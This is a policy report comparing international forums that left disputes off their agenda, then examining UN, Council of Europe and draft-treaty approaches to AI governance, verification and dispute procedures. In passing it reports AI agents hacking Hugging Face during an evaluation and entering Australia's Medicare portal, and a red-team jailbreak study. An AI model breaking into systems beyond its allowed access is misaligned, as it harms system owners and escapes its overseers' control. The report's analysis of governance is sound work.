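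The seven governments broke with Russia over its conduct in Ukraine, which was not on the Council's agenda. The footnote barred members from raising military matters at meetings, but it could not prevent a member from refusing to meet with another.

Military tension in the Arctic has increased since the Arctic Council was founded in 1996. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, so all seven Arctic states other than Russia are now members. The Council did not cause the tension and had no power to reduce it, but the eight states have no regional forum in which to discuss it.

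### US–China maritime talks: safety without sovereignty

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998 to reduce the risk of accidents between their ships and aircraft. Officers discuss recent encounters and how crews should behave, but leave disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea to diplomats. The agreement combines a narrow mandate with a loose form of referral, although no other forum is settling those disputes either.

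China suspended the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The visit had nothing to do with how naval crews behave, but China stopped the talks because the Americans valued them and suspending them was an easy way to show anger. It also suspended talks on climate change, a subject even further from military rivalry.

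The suspension came at a bad time. In October 2023 the US Defense Department said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported fewer of them after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts. The improvement seems to have begun before the maritime talks resumed, which suggests that Chinese pilots were responding to new orders more than to anything the officers had worked out.

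The talks now appear fairly stable. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reports in *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) that the two militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. They reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and set the agenda for 2027. It adds that a separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month.

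The dispute itself has not changed. After the May 2026 round in Hawaii, the Chinese navy praised the professional exchange, then repeated that it opposed American reconnaissance near China and any threat to Chinese sovereignty in the name of freedom of navigation (Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026)). It made a similar complaint after the November 2025 talks, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. In 28 years, these meetings have not led to a wider habit of cooperation. They are valuable for avoiding collisions, but a channel that closes during a political crisis is unavailable when a collision would be most dangerous. The new US–China channel for AI incidents could have the same weakness.

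### The Helsinki process: linking the disputes

European diplomats took the opposite approach in the 1970s. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Eastern Europe's postwar borders. Western governments had little reason to grant this without getting something in return, and they wanted the Soviet bloc to make promises about human rights and let people and information move between East and West. Both sides were interested in trade and technology.

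The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe opened in Helsinki in July 1973. Diplomats sorted the subjects into "baskets" for security, economic cooperation and humanitarian matters, and negotiated them side by side. On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 states, including the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania and Andorra, signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet Union got a statement that frontiers were inviolable, and the West got commitments on human rights, family visits and journalists. The two sides could not have agreed on either subject alone. The exchange was easier to accept because the text was not legally binding.

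The participants slowly came to agree on more. A follow-up meeting in Belgrade in 1977–78 achieved almost nothing. A second opened in Madrid in November 1980, less than a year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and was still in session when Poland declared martial law in December 1981. After a long recess in 1982, delegates agreed in September 1983 to hold a conference in Stockholm on building military confidence. At that conference in 1986, the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military exercises on its own territory, which it had long resisted.

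Linking human rights to borders and trade seems to have helped the Helsinki process survive. The Soviet government disliked having its human rights record discussed, but walking out would have put its gains on borders and trade at risk. Western governments were tempted to leave after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but they would have lost the only place where they could question Soviet officials about political prisoners.

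The original conflict did shrink, since the Cold War ended within fifteen years of the Final Act, but Helsinki's contribution is hard to judge. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague used its text to shame their governments, but Soviet authorities imprisoned or expelled most members of the Moscow Helsinki Group, which dissolved in 1982. Economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions probably mattered more. The strongest claim for Helsinki is that it gave reformers and dissidents a standard that their own leaders had signed.

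Helsinki's organisers also referred one subject, troop cuts, to separate talks, which kept it from blocking the Final Act. NATO and its Soviet-led rival, the Warsaw Pact, discussed the cuts in Vienna from October 1973 to February 1989 without reaching an agreement. They signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in 1990, after starting again with a new mandate and under very different political conditions.

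The Helsinki process became a permanent organisation, the OSCE, in 1995. Its broad agenda did not protect it from the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 Russia blocked an extension of the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine, and the mission had to close. Linking issues keeps a state negotiating only while it wants something that the other states can give.

### The Conference on Disarmament: linkage without a trade

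The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the main multilateral forum for negotiating arms treaties. It has 65 members, including all nine states with nuclear weapons. It decides even procedural matters by consensus, so negotiations cannot begin until every member accepts the programme of work.

Members of the Conference on Disarmament negotiated the chemical weapons ban, which they completed in 1992, and most of the treaty banning nuclear tests. India blocked the test ban treaty at the Conference in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. The Conference has not produced a treaty since.

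Members of the Conference on Disarmament have disagreed over how to prioritise four subjects: nuclear disarmament, a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, weapons in space, and security guarantees for states without nuclear weapons. For years the United States wanted to negotiate only the ban on nuclear material, while China insisted on parallel work on space and many non-aligned states demanded progress on disarmament. In May 2009 members agreed on a programme that covered all four. Pakistan joined the consensus but then blocked the arrangements for carrying out the programme, because it feared that a ban on future production would make India's lead in existing stockpiles permanent.

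Like the Helsinki negotiators, the members of the Conference linked several subjects and decided by consensus, but they got a very different result because they used linkage differently. At Helsinki, each side offered something the other wanted and got something in return in the same document. In Geneva, governments have refused to start work on other subjects unless there is movement on their own. A government can make this demand without giving anything up, and one that prefers the present situation can keep making it indefinitely.

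Participation is excellent, and the body has survived every crisis, but mainly because members lose nothing by attending. Several members' nuclear arsenals have grown in the meantime. States that wanted results went instead to a UN conference that could decide by vote, where 122 of them adopted a treaty in July 2017 prohibiting nuclear weapons. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

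### What the cases have in common

| Body | Who takes part | What members decided | In a crisis | Underlying problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (claims frozen) | 12 states, now 58 | Strong environmental rules until the 1990s, little since | Kept meeting in 1982 | Claims unchanged, but no fighting |
| Arctic Council (military security barred) | All 8 Arctic states, plus observers | Three practical agreements | Carried on in 2014, suspended in 2022 | Military tension has grown |
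| US–China maritime talks (safety only) | Two militaries | Reviews of conduct at sea and in the air | Suspended for 20 months | Sovereignty disputes unchanged |
| Helsinki process (issues linked) | 35 states | Final Act, later inspections | Continued through the crises of 1979–83 | Cold War ended, for several reasons |
| Conference on Disarmament (demands linked) | 65 states | No treaty since 1996 | Continues, without negotiating | Arsenals growing again |

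Exclusion appears to help most with the first two measures, because rivals will join a body that cannot threaten their main interests and will agree on practical matters there. Exclusion's record in crises is mixed. The Arctic Council outlived the regional military meetings in 2014, but neither it nor the maritime talks withstood a serious enough quarrel over a subject outside their remit. Exclusion achieves very little on the last measure, though its supporters would say that this was never the aim.

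Freezing a dispute is more useful than barring it from the agenda, because a freeze can change what states gain by competing. Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, a new station no longer improved anyone's territorial claim. The footnote barring military security from the Arctic Council's agenda left every military incentive as it was. However, states can freeze a legal claim more easily than a capability, since they can agree that a research station has no bearing on ownership, but a new missile adds to military strength whatever they agree.

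Five cases can't establish a general rule, and these five differ in much more than their agendas. In 1959, Antarctica had no permanent population and nothing anyone could mine profitably. The Helsinki negotiators were lucky to be working when both sides wanted calmer relations. Consensus decision-making has held back both the Antarctic meetings and the Conference on Disarmament, so the voting rule may explain some of what looks like the effect of an agenda.

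Selection is also a problem, because states may exclude disputes mainly where they already want to cooperate. Scientists from the twelve original signatories of the Antarctic Treaty had worked together during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, which the treaty's preamble mentions. The Arctic states had been running a joint environmental programme since 1991. In both places, the will to cooperate came first, and the exclusion may only have reflected it. By contrast, governments brought the hardest subjects to Helsinki and Geneva, where talks would probably have succeeded less often under any agenda.

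The Arctic Council and the defence chiefs' meetings offer a fairly direct comparison after Russia annexed Crimea, since both involved the same states, region and crisis. The comparison supports keeping divisive disputes off the agenda, but only in a moderately severe crisis and only as a way to keep practical work going.

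## What AI forums leave off their agenda, and what that has gained them

Governments have set up most of today's AI forums since 2023, and nearly all the founding texts leave out some subject, usually military AI. Because the same frontier model can serve both a hospital and an army, a state with a complaint about a training run first has to find out whether the forum may discuss that run.

### The UN's civilian bodies

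The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States led the negotiations, more than 120 states co-sponsored the text, and it passed without a vote. The resolution excludes military AI but covers the whole life of a civilian system, including design and development, and therefore training. It set goals and principles but did not make rules or start work on a treaty, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024). In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, sponsored by China and supported by the United States, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution created a forum where states could bring complaints.

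In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and negotiators made the exclusion of military AI stricter over successive drafts. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier agreement on digital technology. The next draft stated that the resolution did not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. A July 2025 draft then extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue themselves, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) kept that wording.

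The July change makes it hard for the Panel to argue that only the resolution was confined to civilian AI, and that its experts were free to study what armies did with commercial models. The earlier wording left room for that argument.

The mandates of both the Dialogue and the Panel cover civilian training. The Dialogue's first topic is the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems, so a government could use the meeting to criticise a rival's training run, but the rival would not have to answer. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its only product is a summary by the two co-chairs. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call it a "non-negotiating format". The Panel's 40 experts synthesise existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They have no power to inspect a laboratory,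 but they can study accidents during tests, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the treaty entirely. It does not require parties to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

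Most training disputes would therefore fall outside the convention, but the exception for tests may matter more than its drafters expected. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of unreleased OpenAI models. If agents in a similar test copied people's private data, they would arguably interfere with the right to privacy, and the convention could apply. The developer's home state might reply that the evaluation served national security, especially if it was meant to measure the model's skill at cyberattacks.

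The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union signed the convention on the day it opened, 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed within months. China took no part in the negotiations. The exclusions probably made the American signature possible, since any US administration seems very unlikely to place its armed forces under a European human rights treaty. They made the convention easy to sign but gave governments little reason to ratify it, and a year after it opened it had none of the five ratifications it needed to take effect.

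### The vote on the Panel and the meeting in Geneva

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote in August 2025, but it was divided over the Panel's members. It appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations. The Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had welcomed the proposed members in a joint statement with China, which voted in favour. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* shows that the list included two nominees from the United States.

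The United States accepted the plan in August and opposed the appointments in February. The exclusion of military AI was the same on both dates, so it cannot explain the change. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported strong American objections. The American delegate argued that the Panel overstepped the UN's mandate. Excluding military AI offers little to a government that doesn't want the UN to govern AI at all.

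The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes all 193 UN members as sitting at the same table, which describes who was invited more accurately than who attended. Turnout was high on any of these counts, and more than 60 ministers came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

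The United States took part at working level. A senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Neither the UN nor Tanner and colleagues name China's representative in their accounts. Later in July, China hosted its own AI conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues that month noted that no Western country had signed, and said the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments.

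UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which the Geneva co-chairs saw governments converging:

- AI has great promise, as long as governments weigh its risks and countries build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
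- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these, and none of these would help settle a dispute over a training run. The Panel's co-chairs also kept policy recommendations out of its first report because they feared politicising the evidence. The Panel's mandate did not require them to go this far, since a non-prescriptive report can still set out options, so this topic was excluded by practice.

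The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a slightly more ambitious task, because the resolution asks them to hold consultations between governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Assembly may then decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the Panel during the session that opens in September 2027.

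### Where governments discuss military AI

The UN deals with military AI on a separate track. The General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* covers the whole life of military systems, including development, and explicitly excludes the civilian domain. The Assembly adopted it in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. According to *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026), discussions in 2026 added another forum for military AI.

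The civilian and military tracks together cover all AI, but no UN body is tasked with considering both. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers who map AI initiatives also use military versus non-military as a standard division. This division works well enough for a targeting system or a tax office's chatbot. But a state worried about a general-purpose model that both companies and armed forces will use would have to make separate civilian and military complaints, and neither track has a procedure for complaints.

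Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons, and their best-known result is a set of eleven non-binding principles from 2019. The talks work by consensus, so any military power can hold them back. States that wanted faster progress turned to the General Assembly, which voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold informal consultations in New York. The United States voted in favour, but a year later it and Russia voted against the next resolution.

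Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague in February 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The two have made their few promises on military AI directly to each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent reported a similar but unwritten understanding on military decisions.

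### Declarations that the leading powers declined

The first general AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, focused on the safety of frontier models. Later hosts broadened the agenda. The table lists the general summits' declarations beside those of the military summits.

| Meeting | Main subject | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Military AI | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
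| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier AI safety | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 states and the EU | Yes | No |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Military AI | About 60 states | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 states | No | Yes |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Military AI | 35 states | No | No |
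| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI and its benefits | Almost 90 states and organisations | Yes | Yes |

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons, both of which bear on the choice of agenda. The United States objected to what other participants wanted to regulate, and Vice-President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. Britain objected to what the declaration left out, complaining that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

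China and the United States each had to take a position on three AI initiatives within a few weeks in February 2026. China stayed out of the military declaration in A Coruña but supported the civilian Panel and the civilian declaration in New Delhi, as supporters of excluding military subjects would predict. The United States also refused the military declaration and endorsed the one in New Delhi, but it voted against the Panel. It seems to have objected to a standing UN body more than to any particular subject. The comparison is only suggestive, because the texts also differed in the demands they placed on governments, and China had endorsed a military declaration in 2023 and declined a civilian one in 2024.

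### Proposals for a narrower agenda

The UN bodies leave out military matters and keep human rights and fairness. In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer proposes almost the reverse, an organisation devoted entirely to catastrophic risks from frontier AI, such as loss of control over autonomous systems or their use by rogue actors. It would leave out privacy, bias and market regulation, because she thinks governments with different values cannot agree on them for now. She wants the European Union to start the organisation without writing European views on privacy or content into its charter.

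Bayer's organisation would include companies, researchers and civil society as well as states. One unit would handle emergencies and another would give scientific advice, and both could meet within hours. The organisation would enforce its rules through the application programming interface (API), the connection through which customers' software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. It would license the APIs of high-risk models. If a developer broke the rules, it could remove the developer's API from the register, revoke its access keys or publicly name the developer.

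This design suits some deployment disputes. If a company's agent kept breaking into foreign networks, the organisation could cut off customers' API access to it without first deciding whether the home state was legally responsible. The design would do much less about training, because a model in training does not need a public API. Bayer mentions reducing risk before deployment, but her main sanction takes effect only once a developer wants customers. She acknowledges that unregistered APIs and closed systems could escape, and an army would probably run its most sensitive models on a closed system.

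Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a related suggestion to the Security Council in September 2026, calling for narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted systems for verifying commitments, common standards for testing models, and notification of serious incidents. The ban would be the easiest part to agree on but, alone, the least useful. A treaty has prohibited biological weapons since 1975, yet the Soviet Union, one of its three depositaries, ran a huge secret programme for years. The treaty has no inspectors, and negotiations to add a verification system collapsed in 2001. Verification would give a forum evidence to work with, but it would also make the agreement divisive, since inspectors might need access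 to models that companies and armies keep secret.

### Where civilian AI ends

Critics of the UN's approach can argue, with good evidence from American policy, that the boundary between civilian and military AI fails where the stakes are highest. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead this work, while the civilian standards institute is consulted. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms concerned models that the company also sells to ordinary businesses.

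States have policed a similar boundary before. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. Its inspectors can weigh the material, seal it and notice when some is missing. This kind of check would not work for an AI model, because a government can copy the weights within hours and run the same model in a health ministry and a missile command without removing anything from the civilian side.

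The objection is stronger for training disputes than for deployment disputes. Once someone is using a model, it is often clear whether the user is a company or an army. When OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, that was not a military use, so the Global Dialogue may discuss it. At the start of a training run, though, nobody can say for certain who will use the result. A home state that wanted to avoid discussion could point to a defence contract and call the run military, and the resolution names no one to decide whether that is true.

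The Panel has managed reasonably well so far. Its brief on the Hugging Face attack dealt with security without discussing armed forces, and no government is known to have used the exclusion to stop the Panel's work. But the Panel has published only one annual report, and it relies on others' existing research.

### States that want access first

Bayer's list of divisive subjects reflects quarrels between the United States, Europe and China. Many other governments care more about who gets to use and build AI. The organisers of the Geneva meeting received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

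The distribution of computing power helps explain this. The UN Panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub.

Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, argue that capacity is the foundation of AI governance, not a secondary development issue. A country can't enforce safety rules if its regulators can't evaluate a model and its judges can't follow the evidence. They add that policymakers in Asia and the Pacific are so busy keeping up with foreign technology that discussion of catastrophic risk there has barely progressed. In a dispute, a state without technical staff would likewise struggle to show which agent had entered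 its networks, whatever the forum.

Leaving access off the agenda also removes something the leading states could trade. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain might give countries computing time or help with testing in return for accepting safety rules and inspections. A body that deals only with catastrophic risk could ask countries to accept those rules and inspections but would have little to offer them.

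Supporters of a narrow agenda can reply that most of these countries have no frontier developer, so a safety agreement could work without them at first. That is partly right for training but less convincing for deployment, because companies build data centres in many countries and an agent can run on servers in any of them.

### Who gains from a narrow agenda

A body that discusses only the dangers of frontier models will depend heavily on the companies and governments that have them, because few others can test them. Those companies and governments could define danger in ways that spare their own products. They could also support licensing rules that they already meet and a newcomer could not afford. Bayer warns that the organisation could turn into a "cartel of early adopters". Her safeguards include rotating seats, published decisions and a right of appeal. These would help, though a small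 state would still need experts to use them.

At the Security Council, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said the greatest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few countries and the rest. His company publishes open models, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but many governments share the concern. A ban on large training runs would preserve the lead of states that had already completed theirs, unless it also limited what they could do with the results.

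A broad agenda doesn't necessarily protect smaller states. Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to connect risks, benefits and rules, but warn that weaker governments could still be marginalised if its procedures reproduce existing power imbalances. Although they favour a broad agenda, they also say the Dialogue must not drift into a debate over technological sovereignty, because that would deepen the divisions between blocs.

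### How far the record goes

Leaving military matters out seems to have widened participation in AI forums somewhat. The broadest gatherings have been civilian, and the choice of subject seems to have mattered to China. But these gatherings have also asked governments for very little, which may explain the wide participation at least as well. The military resolution of December 2024 received 159 votes, more than the 117 for appointing the civilian Panel, so states will evidently support a text on a sensitive subject if it asks little of them.

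The civilian bodies have produced a scientific report, a summary and several declarations, but no duty that one state could accuse another of breaking. The military forums haven't done much better. None of these forums is known to have heard a complaint by one state against another, so we don't yet know how well any of them would withstand one. The critics' case also rests partly on prediction, since there is no narrow frontier-risk body to show whether it would favour the leaders.

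Several observations over the next two years would help to separate the two sides:

- Whether the Assembly renews the Dialogue and the Panel with the same limits, and whether the United States sends more senior people or votes against them again. Continued opposition would suggest that excluding military AI does not win over a government that rejects the forum itself.
- What happens when a state first argues that a general-purpose model is outside the Panel's mandate because an army uses it. If the Panel goes on studying the model's civilian risks, the boundary is workable. If it drops the subject, or loses access to evidence, the critics are right.
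- Whether states without frontier developers would sign a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons that offered them no technology or training. Wide support would favour Bayer and Amodei, while demands for access as the price of joining would favour Bąk and colleagues.
- Whether the US–China dialogue makes progress on civilian incidents while the two governments also negotiate on military AI. If a military quarrel stops work on incidents, that would strengthen the case for separate tracks, provided that a purely civilian channel between the same governments kept working through the same quarrel.

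## Writing a dispute procedure into a new AI agreement

None of the AI forums that governments have set up since 2023 has a procedure for one state to complain about another. A new agreement on frontier AI could include one, and members would consent to it when they joined, before any of them had been accused of a violation. The drafters would have to decide who may complain, how to establish the facts, who rules on them and by what vote, what a violator must do, where to refer a deadlock, and what happens when a member leaves.

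The best model among treaties in force is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague administers. It has 193 parties, including the United States and China. It covers private factories that handle dangerous chemicals for lawful purposes and, like AI companies, guard their trade secrets.

Two draft AI agreements borrow from it. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Both would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs, and monitor runs above 10^22. Their dispute articles are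 almost identical, but they put very different bodies in charge.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Book's draft treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for answering a query | 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object | Needs a majority of the council | Needs every council member's consent |
| Council | 41 elected states | 15 states, five with permanent seats | United States and China at first |
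| Usual voting rule | Two thirds of all members | Majority | Consensus |
| International Court of Justice (ICJ) | If both sides agree | No provision | No provision |
| Notice of withdrawal | 90 days | 12 months | 12 months |

### Who may complain

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may question any other party's compliance, even if it has suffered no harm itself. Both AI drafts adopt this rule, which would remove the standing problem that a state faces in court when a training run threatens everyone equally. Companies, individuals and states outside the agreement could not bring complaints, although the drafts would protect employees who report violations and would void any contract that forbids such reports.

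Even a state with the right to complain may not want to accuse an ally or the country that supplies its chips. The convention partly solves this by requiring the OPCW's own staff to tell its Executive Council about any doubt they cannot resolve with the state concerned. The AI drafts similarly let the council act on its staff's analysis. Drafters should keep this provision because it lets an investigation start without any government making an accusation.

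Under the convention, a state that doubts another state's compliance first asks it for clarification. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* requires the other state to answer within 10 days and explain how its information resolves the doubt. If the answer is inadequate, the Executive Council can ask for a group of experts to examine the evidence, and the complaining state can request a special session of the Council. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the complaining state can request a special session of all the parties, which needs the support of a third of them.

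A state can meet a deadline without giving a useful answer. In October 2021, 45 states used this procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, but mostly with questions of its own.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the AI draft halves the deadline because digital developments spread quickly, and that even five days may be too long. The content of the answer probably matters more than the deadline, but neither AI draft requires the accused state to explain how its answer resolves the doubt or to supply particular records. An annex could require a list of the chips at the site, the site's electricity use and a log of the jobs that ran there.

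The Council of Europe's AI convention shows how little a dispute clause can contain. The parties choose their own peaceful means of resolving a dispute, and they can ask the Conference of the Parties to help them reach a friendly settlement. The convention sets no deadline, provides for no inspection and gives nobody the power to decide the dispute.

### Inspecting a suspected site

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site where one party suspects another of breaking the rules. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, considers it the most significant feature of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and no national of either may join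 the inspection team.

The AI drafts cite this procedure as their model but reverse its most important feature. Under the book's draft, the accuser needs a majority of the council, or eight votes, to get a challenge inspection. Under the MIRI agreement, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centre by withholding consent. Both drafts also require the inspected state to approve the inspectors. They provide for lists of approved names but have no provision for a state that rejects everyone on the list.

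The timetable would need changes too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice and may then dispute the site's boundary, so inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they get inside. In the meantime, the state must record the vehicles leaving the site. This delay makes sense for a chemical plant, where traces of nerve agent are hard to remove, but a data centre's operator could erase its logs in minutes and send a model abroad over a cable.

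The AI drafts shorten the wait to 24 hours and allow officials to inspect people and vehicles leaving the site, but do not cover the site's network connections. A better text would require the host to preserve all logs and saved copies of models from the moment it receives notice, and would let inspectors monitor outgoing network traffic.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the convention. Governments may fear an inspection of their own sites in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The procedure may still deter cheating, but it is untested. An AI agreement should therefore rely more on routine monitoring than on challenge inspections, because routine monitoring does not require one state to accuse another and produces the records that a later dispute would need.

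### Proving what a run did without exposing secrets

Inspectors in a chemical plant can look for a banned substance without learning the whole production process. In an AI data centre, the code, training data and model weights that show what a developer did are often also what a competitor or a foreign army would most like to copy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets in two ways:

- During a challenge inspection, the host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off its computers. Logging off could hide all the relevant evidence in a data centre.
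- Inspectors may report only facts relevant to compliance, and must keep secrets for five years after they leave. A special commission considers disputes between a member and the organisation over leaks, but the organisation is not liable for its staff's breaches.

A developer could lose an asset worth billions of dollars if the final weights of its frontier model leaked, so it would probably press its government to refuse access unless the agreement provided compensation.

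Some questions can be answered without looking at the code. The AI drafts measure computing power in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second. A site with 1,000 such chips, running at full speed for ten days, could perform at most about 8.6 × 10^23 operations. This is below the limit of 10^24, so a list of chips and a record of their running time would be enough to show that the site had stayed under it, provided the site was not sharing the work with another.

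If the site could have exceeded the limit, the inspectors would also need to know whether its chips were training a model or serving customers. The drafts suggest measuring power and network activity, and rerunning a declared job to check that it gives the declared result. The developer could also regularly deposit digital fingerprints of its code, data and saved models. Such a fingerprint reveals nothing about a file but changes if anyone alters the file. In a dispute, a panel could check a few files against their fingerprints on a sealed computer at the site and report only whether the declaration was true.

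The MIRI agreement is less consistent about secrecy. It would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each large training site and forbid them to remove data or storage devices. But its technical body could demand copies of the trained model, and would have to pass all the information it received to both governments. Another article denies governments access to models they did not train, unless the owner agrees. The text doesn't specify which of these rules would prevail. Its introduction lists leaks of sensitive information as a risk of the plan.

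The book's draft would keep information about declared runs secret until the new agency found a violation. It would then give every party enough information to judge for itself, which could reveal a developer's methods to all of them. A safer rule would show the evidence to a small panel with security clearance and give the other parties only the panel's findings.

### What a technical panel can settle

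After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, OPCW experts took their own samples. In April they confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity, but did not say where it came from or who had used it. Britain already blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and the experts' report did not end the dispute.

A technical panel on AI could likewise determine how many chips a site contained, roughly how much computation a run used, whether a log was genuine, and which agent entered a network. Like the scientists who assisted the *Trail Smelter* tribunal, it could recommend safeguards and test whether they worked. It could not decide whether a state was responsible for a company's conduct, or what penalty would be fair.

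Some seemingly technical questions depend on what the agreement means. Suppose a developer trains two models with 6 × 10^23 operations each and then merges them. Experts can confirm both figures, but deciding whether this was one run above the limit or two runs below it requires interpreting the agreement.

Safety raises a different difficulty, because a panel can report that a model passed an agreed test but not that nobody will ever defeat its safeguards. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an experiment in which well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Finke adds that governments might reject an expert council's overall judgement because they weigh unemployment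 against catastrophe differently, or because some are more cautious than others.

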